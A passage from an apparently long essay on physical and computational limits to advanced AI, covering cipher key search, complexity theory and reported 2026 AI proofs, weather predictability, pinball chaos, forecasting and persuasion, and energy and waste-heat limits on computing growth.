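For AES-256 this means 2.7 × 10³⁸ rounds, about as many steps as an ordinary search through 128-bit keys. The rounds must run one after another, so at a billion a second they would take 8 × 10²¹ years. Sharing the work among a million quantum computers would make the search only 1,000 times faster. Theorists have proved that no quantum method can do much better if the only way to learn about a key is to try it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson says at the top of every page of his blog, including *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that quantum computers will not solve hard problems instantly by trying all solutions in parallel.

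A flaw in AES could help an attacker far more than a quantum computer could. Nobody has proved that guessing keys is the best attack on the cipher, and each bit of the key that a flaw reveals halves the search. The best published attack on full AES that works against a single unknown key reduces the work by a factor of only about three. If a new attack cut the search to 2⁸⁰ keys, the Landauer minimum would fall to about 3,500 joules, enough to warm a cup of water by three or four degrees.

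AI systems have begun to look for such flaws. The programmer Simon Willison writes on his blog (2026) that Anthropic spent $100,000 on computing to find cryptographic weaknesses with its model Mythos Preview. An attacker may also be able to avoid the cipher. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods used by the American intelligence agency NSA, including stealing keys, tapping cables and planting hardware in computers on their way to customers.

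### Hard problems that people solve every day

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that complexity theory puts few useful limits on what an AI could do. Most of the theory's results concern solving problems exactly in the worst case, which people seldom need to do.

Modern 3-SAT programs set one variable, work out which others this forces, and continue until they reach a contradiction. They then add a clause that records its cause, so that they don't repeat the mistake. Gwern cites a planning problem from 2012 with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses, which a program solved in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate it into this form. Trying every setting would have been hopeless, but practical problems often have a structure that allows such shortcuts. Cipher designers try to remove any useful structure. One can also write the search for an AES key as a satisfiability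 problem, but these programs can't solve it.

Approximate answers are often enough. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem in NP. Researchers have found the exact answer for a case with 85,900 locations. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length, so close that a delivery company would gain very little from improving it.

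Approximate solutions can also be hard to find. If each clause of a 3-SAT problem contains three different variables, random guesses satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction above seven-eighths, even when some setting of the variables satisfies every clause.

### Naam's argument from chemistry

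Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, thinks that problems of this kind would prevent an AI from rapidly making itself much more intelligent. In an essay that Gwern quotes, he points out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s. Chemical modelling is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the molecule's size.

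Naam applies the same rule to the design of minds. If the work needed to create a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the work, but could create a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that created it. In a later post, intelligence levelled off in almost every model where difficulty grew faster than intelligence.

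His general point about computing is sound. The table starts from a problem of size 100 and shows the size the same method could handle with a million times more computing.

| Steps for a problem of size N | New size |
|---|---|
| N | 100 million |
| N log N (sorting) | 27 million |
| N² (the fastest chemistry methods) | 100,000 |
| N⁷ (a standard method for accurate chemistry) | 720 |
| 2ᴺ (trying every setting in 3-SAT) | 120 |

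Gwern replies that an AI could copy itself, so its successor need never be less intelligent. He also objects that Naam's models hold the amount of computing fixed, whereas an AI could acquire more. Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. By the usual formula it would score 94 per cent against him, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Gwern thinks each extra neuron brought a smaller benefit than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, have transformed the planet.

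Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a problem that can be exponentially hard, has since become evidence for Gwern's side. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from known structures instead of simulating the physics of folding, and it is not guaranteed to succeed in the worst case.

Gwern's case that complexity theory doesn't rule out powerful AI is stronger than the opposing one. He quotes Aaronson, who also argues that machines could surpass people using imperfect shortcuts, as long as theirs were better than ours. But Gwern goes too far in claiming that any one of his objections is enough to defeat the opposing case. Copying an AI doesn't make it more intelligent, and extra hardware helps very little with an exponential task unless somebody finds a shortcut. Naam's N² was only an analogy,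 and experiments would have to settle whether designing better minds is an exponential task.

### Bounds that AI systems have moved

AI systems now find some of these shortcuts themselves. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, but Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough. Splitting 4 × 4 matrices into 2 × 2 blocks and using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 49 multiplications. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best, found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48.

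Applied repeatedly, Strassen's method takes time proportional to N²·⁸¹, and AlphaEvolve's takes N²·⁷⁹. AlphaEvolve did not improve the best theoretical bound, because theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, though these are too cumbersome for real computers. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published a claimed proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. On the same day it published a faster Fourier transform, the procedure that splits a signal into its frequencies. Its running time would grow roughly as n√(log n) instead of n log n. Both claims need independent confirmation, and their practical value depends on how well the methods run on real hardware.

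The most prominent claim concerns 3-SAT. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. This is a stronger statement than P ≠ NP. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. The new methods take about

2^(C n log log n / √(log n))

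steps, where C is another constant. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, but the number of steps still grows faster than any fixed power of n. P could therefore still differ from NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, adds that the travelling salesman problem gets no faster, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

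The two results remain unconfirmed, though they are probably correct. Genewein and colleagues call them "candidate refutations". The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) said the outcome was still open. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

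Many specialists are treating the hypothesis as refuted without waiting for the review. Fortnow considers it "toast", although he had not checked the proof himself. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) builds a new algorithm on the result, but *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the preprints "claim to refute" the hypothesis.

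Even if the proofs are correct, nobody could use the new methods. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude, estimates that Anthropic's method would beat existing ones on general 3-SAT problems only when they have more than about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 2²⁶⁶.

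Many earlier results about hard problems that relied on the hypothesis also survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker conjecture from 1990. The conjecture is that no method can solve satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new methods don't contradict it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to this conjecture in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, which treats the original hypothesis as false.

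AI systems may also have proved that some problems are hard. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent, which is ad + bc for a 2 × 2 matrix, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Computers can calculate determinants of large matrices quickly, but Valiant conjectured that no arithmetic circuit can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the matrix's size.

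Anthropic's proof passed its Lean checks, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying that no human mathematician had checked it. Lean also can't guarantee that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Valiant's problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and solving it does not settle P versus NP itself. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the work may bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that solving it will probably require new methods.

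A solution to P versus NP would threaten ciphers such as AES only if it proved that P equals NP and led to a method fast enough to run. A proof that P differs from NP would give an attacker no new way to break a cipher. The warning in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets will be at risk if AI solves the problem therefore applies only to the first case.

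## Weather and other systems that resist prediction

Weather is hard to forecast because nobody knows the exact state of the air at the start, and small errors in that state grow until the forecast is worthless. The obstacle is not the number of steps, as it is in breaking a good cipher, since computers can work through the equations of the atmosphere much faster than the weather unfolds.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An initial error δ₀ becomes δ₀e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the growth rate, known as the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast remains useful for a time

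T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors double every two days, their growth rate λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely then extends the forecast by (ln 10)/0.35 days, or about 6.6 days. The next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. Extending the forecast by three months would take measurements 35 trillion times as precise.

### Why the horizon may be finite

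This formula sets no limit on how far ahead a forecaster could predict the weather if instruments kept improving. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz thought that the atmosphere might have such a limit. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that some fluids that follow exact laws are "observationally indistinguishable" from fluids that behave partly at random.

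His argument starts from the fact that air moves in eddies of many sizes, and that errors double faster in the small ones. A thunderstorm can change completely in an hour, while a winter storm takes days. An error in a small eddy soon makes the forecast of that eddy useless, then spoils the eddies twice as large, and so on upwards. In ordinary turbulence, the time each stage takes is proportional to the size of the eddy to the power of two-thirds, so halving the size multiplies the time by 0.63. If the last and largest stage takes a time τ, all the stages together take at most

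τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ...) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ

The number of stages is unlimited, but their sum is finite, and the first ten make up 99 per cent of it. Someone who could already observe eddies a thousand times smaller than the largest would therefore gain at most another 1 per cent from perfect instruments. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) argues that Lorenz used the term "butterfly effect" for this absolute barrier, not for the milder sensitivity found in every chaotic system.

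The sum is finite only if small eddies have enough energy. In Lorenz's model, energy falls as a power of the wavenumber, which is the number of waves per unit of distance. The horizon is finite if that power is less than 3, but there may be no limit if it is more than 3. The power is 5/3 in ordinary turbulence and roughly 5/3 in the atmosphere at scales below a few hundred kilometres. At larger scales in the atmosphere, it is close to 3.

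According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for an energy spectrum with the 5/3 power. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest errors were in the largest waves, so small eddies may often not be what limits a forecast in practice. A letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* adds that a real butterfly could not cause a tornado, because friction between air molecules would dominate at that scale. This weakens the metaphor but hardly affects Lorenz's argument, since thunderstorms are far bigger than butterflies and supply plenty of small errors.

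### Ten days now, perhaps fifteen

Forecasters usually judge a model by how well it predicts the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up. They compare the predicted and actual departures from normal, and call a forecast skilful while the correlation between them is at least 0.6. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports that forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF's model stay skilful for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier.

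One study estimated how much further ahead forecasts could reach by comparing a weather model's simulations with one another. It ran groups of ten simulations from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The simulations in each group started with only slight differences. In one set, these differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and after 10 to 12 days the simulations were as far apart as randomly chosen weather. In the other set, the starting differences were a tenth as large, and reaching that point took 14 or 15 days.

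Ten times better measurements would thus add three to five days, rather than the 6.6 in the example above. The next improvement would add much less. Zhang and colleagues described the growth of the error ε, measured as a share of its maximum, by

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β is the rate at which small ones, such as thunderstorms, add error. A tiny error would take a very long time to grow without β, which makes the error increase at the rate β even if it starts at zero. With an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰, the curve was nearly the same as in the second set of simulations. Smaller weather systems have shorter prediction limits, of less than three days for those under 200 km across and less than five days for those under 400 km.

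A 15-day forecast reaches 1.5 times as far ahead as a 10-day one. Weather forecasting is therefore about as close to its estimated limit as a transatlantic cable is to the speed of light, though the weather estimate is much less certain. Twin simulations measure how fast two runs of the same model diverge, which indicates the atmosphere's limit only if errors grow in the model as they do in real air. An American model with a finer grid gave similar results, but the researchers could run only one pair of ten-day simulations. They think better models would probably contain more small-scale instabilities, which would make their estimate somewhat optimistic.

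AI has reduced the computing needed for weather forecasts much more than it has extended their range. The new models are trained on about 40 years of past weather and predict 6 to 24 hours ahead at a time, without calculating the physics in between. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, say that such models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need orders of magnitude less computing. Yet when they tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather in 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days, about as long as Zhang and colleagues had found for the European model. AI models also do badly on extremes that have no precedent in their training data. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for a simulated year and found that some became numerically unstable,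 drifted away from a realistic climate or stopped reproducing the seasons.

### Searching for a better starting state

Vonich and Hakim (2025), two researchers at the University of Washington, challenged the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to run a forecast for a date in 2020. They compared the forecast with the weather that had followed and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They then adjusted the starting state slightly and repeated the process many times.

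Adjusting the starting state cut the squared error after ten days by 86 per cent on average across 732 starting times, and the error fell in every case. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts stayed skilful for 27.5 days. The adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Vonich and Hakim argued that if small errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, no starting state should produce a skilful forecast after that.

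The method requires data on the later weather, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. They show at most that a good starting state exists, and finding it in advance would be extremely hard. When GraphCast runs from two nearly identical states, the difference between them doubles about once a day. At that rate, extending the forecast range from 10 days to 27.5 would require a starting error about 185,000 times smaller.

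It is also unclear whether the adjusted states were closer to the truth, because errors in the starting state can cancel GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Part of the difference may be because Pangu-Weather could use only half of the adjusted information.

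Their later work weakens the case further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the ten-day error by 76 per cent, almost the same as the 79 per cent they got from adjusting the starting state. A good fit to known weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When they accepted only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, the reduction in GraphCast's error from new starting states alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent. They now say they are less sure that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

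AI models also lack the effect that Lorenz described. In physics-based models, very small errors grow much faster than large ones during the first day or two. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models and found that they fail to capture this rapid early growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. A version of Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps captures more of these motions. Its errors grew more like those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only two days. Some of that loss of skill may instead come from the model reusing its own output, which it does 24 times as often as a model with 24-hour steps.

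Vonich and Hakim suggest that the missing effect may not be a defect, because small errors may only weakly influence large weather systems. If they are right, the limit for predicting large systems could be well beyond two weeks. But an experiment in a model without fast-growing small errors cannot show that such errors are harmless in the real atmosphere, so the twin simulations remain the better evidence for now.

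Averages and slow patterns can be predicted further ahead than daily weather. ECMWF reported in 2015 that it could predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical rain, about 27 days ahead, and sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes an AI model that was trained on more than 10,000 years of simulated climate and matched ECMWF's system for forecasts weeks to months ahead. Such forecasts can show that a month will probably be wet, but not whether it will rain on a given day.

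### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The same mathematics applies to much simpler systems. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculated how long anyone could predict the path of a ball bouncing between three round disks. He ignored friction and assumed perfect bounces, which makes the ball easier to predict than a real one.

Suppose that two balls approach a disk of radius R on parallel paths, a tiny distance x apart. They strike the curved surface at slightly different angles, and afterwards their directions differ by at least 2x/R. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next disk, they are at least

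(2L/R)x

apart. With disks of 2 cm radius and gaps of 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and the ball may then miss the next disk altogether. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict more than 12 bounces.

Heninger justifies the starting error with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object's position and speed can both be known. But the principle is much less restrictive for a heavy ball than for an atom. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Heat makes the atoms in the disks vibrate by far more than that, so the practical limit is still close to Heninger's. Even if the quantum limit were the only one, an error ten million times smaller would add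 only ten bounces, for a total of 22.

### Steering what nobody can predict

Good pinball players score far more than beginners because, Heninger explains, they catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it, which keeps it away from the disks. He takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that avoiding chaotic situations is "what 'controlling' usually looks like". Another, under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, wrote that intelligence is about pushing events in an intended direction rather than passively predicting them.

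Frequent correction makes a long prediction unnecessary. Suppose a machine could measure the ball to a hundredth of a millimetre after each bounce and nudge it back on course. The next bounce would turn that error into roughly a twentieth of a millimetre, and the machine would correct it again, so the error would never build up and the game could go on indefinitely. Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer, because a small push has a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA used small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet it had not been built to visit.

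Steering a system like the weather requires fresh measurements and a strong enough push before the error grows too large to correct. Nobody has the means to do this to a winter storm. People instead limit the damage with roofs, flood barriers and reservoirs, none of which require knowing the weather six months ahead.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that arguments like Heninger's prove too much, because replacing "superintelligence" with "humans" throughout would lead to the conclusion that people can't achieve much either. This is a fair objection to treating chaos as a general limit on ability. It doesn't affect the calculation, though, so any plan by a human or a superintelligence that depends on knowing where the ball will be after 30 bounces will fail.

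### Forecasting human affairs

Human affairs may be chaotic too. AI Impacts thinks chaos probably amplifies microscopic noise in at least some parts of the brain, but notes that people might be controllable even if they are not predictable. No known equation describes an election, so researchers can't calculate how far ahead one can be predicted the way Zhang and colleagues did for storms. They have to estimate the limit by comparing forecasters with each other.

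In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think few real tasks leave as much room above human performance as chess, where computers are far better than people. In many other tasks, some error is unavoidable because the events themselves are partly random, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe trained people are already close to the lowest error possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

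A standard way of scoring forecasts shows what irreducible error means. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can remove the first term, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70 per cent chance. A forecaster who says 60 per cent adds only 0.01 through the second term, for an average score of 0.22, slightly worse than the 0.21 of a forecaster who says 70 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that the second term is already small for the best human forecasters.

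The true probability also depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that looks like a coin toss a year ahead may be nearly certain to someone with good polls the night before. Better information can therefore lower the floor, as it can for weather, and an AI system that reads every local newspaper might have a lower floor than a team of people.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had a better Brier score (0.081) than the best language model it had tested (0.101). AI systems have since caught up in at least one contest, the cup that the forecasting website Metaculus runs each season, in which people and AI systems predict the same events. The best AI entrant came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system won one of the cups in 2026.

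That win is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI would stay behind trained people, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI can go far beyond them. One contest is a small sample. Suppose it had 60 independent questions, each about an event with a 70 per cent chance. A forecaster who correctly said 70 per cent every time would fail to beat someone who always said 60 per cent in about a quarter of such contests. The winner of a cup with hundreds of entrants has also usually had some luck. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, AI systems would have to beat good human teams clearly over several hundred questions. A draw is what one would expect if both were near the limit of what can be predicted.

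The evidence against the claim is stronger for persuasion. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that their AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The canvassers therefore can't have been close to the best possible performance.

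Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower, however, because it concerned people acting against their own interests. They had already objected to an earlier study that used donations, since many people give to charity willingly. Persuading people to donate more is different from talking them into a ruinous investment or into handing over a password. The later study therefore refutes the broad claim that trained persuaders are near the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't test the narrower prediction. A direct test would require researchers to talk people into choices that harm them, which few ethics committees would allow.

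## Energy supply: from the Earth's sunlight to the whole Sun

Weather forecasting may already be close to its limit, but energy use could grow enormously before reaching its own. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 × 10¹⁸ joules, an average of about 19 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts). About 174,000 TW of sunlight falls on the Earth, which absorbs some 122,000 TW and reflects the rest. The Sun's whole output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 20 trillion times what people use.

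These gaps look smaller when counted in doublings. Tom Murphy's Do the Math essay *Galactic-Scale Energy* assumes that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, because at that rate it increases tenfold every century and doubles about every 30 years. American energy use has grown by 2.9 per cent a year since 1650. World energy use has risen sixfold in 75 years, or 2.4 per cent a year, but grew by only 1.7 per cent in 2025.

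| Energy supply | Watts | Doublings from present use | Years at 2.3% | Years at 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 | 260 | 350 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 12.6 | 380 | 520 |
| The whole Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44 | 1,330 | 1,820 |

The first row is Murphy's estimate for panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. If robot factories could double the energy supply every year, the supply would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in 13 years and the Sun's total output in 44.

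### When waste heat boils the oceans

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. As Do the Math (2011) explains, the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. This is the Stefan–Boltzmann law. If the Earth absorbs S watts of sunlight at an average surface temperature T₀, and people add D watts of new heat, the temperature settles at

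T = T₀(1 + D/S)^(1/4)

The Earth's average surface temperature is now about 288 K. To raise it to 373 K, the boiling point of water, waste heat (D) would have to be 1.8 times absorbed sunlight (S), or 221,000 TW. That is about 11,600 times present energy use, a level we would reach in just over 400 years if energy use grew tenfold each century. Serious damage would come much earlier. By the same formula, waste heat now warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree, but at that growth rate it would add one degree after 195 years and ten degrees after 300.

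The formula assumes that the greenhouse effect stays the same. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so the real temperature would probably rise faster.

The result is the same whether the heat comes from coal, nuclear fission or fusion. Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, because they mostly redirect energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. But at Murphy's growth rate, energy use would outgrow that supply after 380 years, and sunlight beamed down from space would add new heat just as a reactor does. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models the effect on living things as well as on temperature. It finds that persistent exponential growth in energy use would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from the star or from the planet.

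Fusion therefore offers less room for growth on Earth than sunlight does, although its fuel is almost unlimited. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the deuterium in the oceans could supply 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough for 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. But fusion plants could produce only about 90 times as much energy as we use today before their heat warmed the planet by one degree.

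Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate that if AI made energy use grow by 15 per cent a year, the Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years, as quoted in DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026). The blogger, who thinks AI is a bubble, adds that people could not survive nearly that long. A larger problem is that the calculation applies the recent growth rate of data centres to all the energy people use from the start. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, about 0.3 per cent of the world's energy. Starting from that figure adds 39 years, so data centres' energy use would have to grow by 15 per cent a year for more than a century to bring the Earth to boiling point.

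### Growth without more energy

Murphy says at the outset that the assumptions behind his calculation are "deeply flawed". His point is that energy use can't keep growing at its historical rate for even a few more centuries. In a dialogue with an unnamed economist, he also argued that economic growth must end.

The economist Noah Smith, who trained as a physicist, replied on his blog Noahpinion. He accepts the arithmetic of waste heat but denies that economists have overlooked anything. In their models, long-term growth means only a trend that outlasts the business cycle, which is one lasting more than a decade or two. He hopes no economist thinks people today base their decisions on the economy in 400 years. He also points out that growth means more value, which need not take more energy. For example, people might spend much of their time in virtual worlds, where a better apple takes hardly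 any more energy than a worse one.

Murphy had expected this answer and argued that if energy became a tiny part of the economy, it would be so cheap that somebody could buy all of it and bring everything else to a stop, so its price must have a floor. Smith correctly replies that air is also essential and costs nothing, yet nobody corners the market in it, because the price would rise as soon as anyone tried. At the end of the dialogue, Murphy concedes that life could keep improving with a constant supply of energy, though he prefers to call that development. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, he maintains that efficiency and a shift towards services are real but also limited.

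The record of the past 75 years partly supports each of them. The world economy grew 14-fold while energy use grew sixfold, so each joule now supports 2.3 times as much output, an improvement of 1.1 per cent a year. If energy use stopped growing and this improvement continued, the roughly sevenfold gain available from better engines, houses and vehicles would be used up in about 170 years. Further growth would have to come from goods whose value depends little on energy. Computing is the best candidate, since the energy per operation could still fall by several orders of magnitude.

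The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects this looser connection to hold for AI in the near future. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4 per cent, because most of the growth would be in office work and in rich countries.

### How much computing the Earth's sunlight could power

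Forethought's note on the limits to AI uses the energy supply to estimate how far chip production could expand. In March 2025 Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. It thought this share could grow 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000. Together these two increases give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude.

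The starting share is now too low. Epoch AI (2026) reports that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) in mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. Over a year, 31 GW would come to 272 terawatt-hours (TWh). IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) gives world electricity use as 28,600 TWh in 2025 and forecasts growth of 3.6 per cent in 2026, so AI's share would be about 0.9 per cent. This is an upper estimate because not every chip runs at full power all the time. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips that manufacturers have sold by 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. Business Today (2026) reports a similar figure from Stanford University of 29.6 GW in late 2025, of which the chips took 11.8 GW.

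AI's share could grow only 11- to 33-fold from 0.9 per cent before reaching Forethought's 10 to 30 per cent. Earth-based energy could then support 33,000 to 100,000 times as many chips. That is an increase of 4.5 to 5 orders of magnitude, compared with 5.5 before rounding from the original figures.

The factor of 3,000 is also generous. World electricity use averages about 3.3 TW, so 3,000 times as much would be about 9,800 TW. Covering all the world's land with Murphy's panels would produce 7,000 TW. Better panels could make up the difference, but there would be no land left for farms, forests or cities. Covering a tenth of the land would produce only a tenth as much. Producing 9,800 TW by fusion instead would warm the Earth by five or six degrees.

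None of this limits AI at present. According to the IEA, slow grid connections and shortages of gas turbines, transformers and memory chips are holding data centres back. Some American developers are building their own gas-fired power stations because they can't wait for a connection. The IEA still expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, nearly twice as much as in 2025.

### Data centres in orbit

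Forethought adds another nine orders of magnitude for solar power in space, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. Using much of that energy on the ground would produce enough heat to kill people, so the computers would have to be in space too.

A few companies have begun to try this, for more immediate reasons. A solar panel in a suitable orbit is in sunlight nearly all the time and can produce several times as much energy as one on the ground, and it needs no grid connection or planning permission. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to American regulators for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Most of the engineering needed to reach that scale remains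 to be done.

Cooling is the best-known difficulty. On the ground, air and water carry heat away from a chip, but in orbit heat can leave only as radiation because the surrounding vacuum, though cold, is an excellent insulator. Zhu and Zhu (2026) say in their speculative essay *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that data centres drawing gigawatts would need radiators of several square kilometres. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives much the same answer. A good flat radiator at 300 K gives off about 830 watts per square metre from its two sides, so one gigawatt would take 1.2 square kilometres. Running the radiator at 350 K would nearly halve the area, but the chips would be hotter.

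But the solar panels would be bigger than the radiator, because at 30 per cent efficiency they would need almost 2.5 square kilometres to supply the same gigawatt. Radiators are therefore no more of a physical obstacle than the panels, and weight is the harder problem. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has written of satellites that provide 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. That allows ten kilograms per kilowatt for 2.5 square metres of solar panel, 1.2 square metres of radiator, the chips and the structure holding them together. Launch costs matter just as much. Google's researchers think orbital computing could compete with data centres on the ground if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, a twentieth of the price on a Falcon 9.

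### Taking Mercury apart

Capturing the Sun's whole output would take a swarm of collectors all around it. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed something similar in 1960. Nachtrieb and Smith note that a solid shell would be unstable and mechanically impossible, so the collectors would have to orbit separately and transmit their power by laser or microwave.

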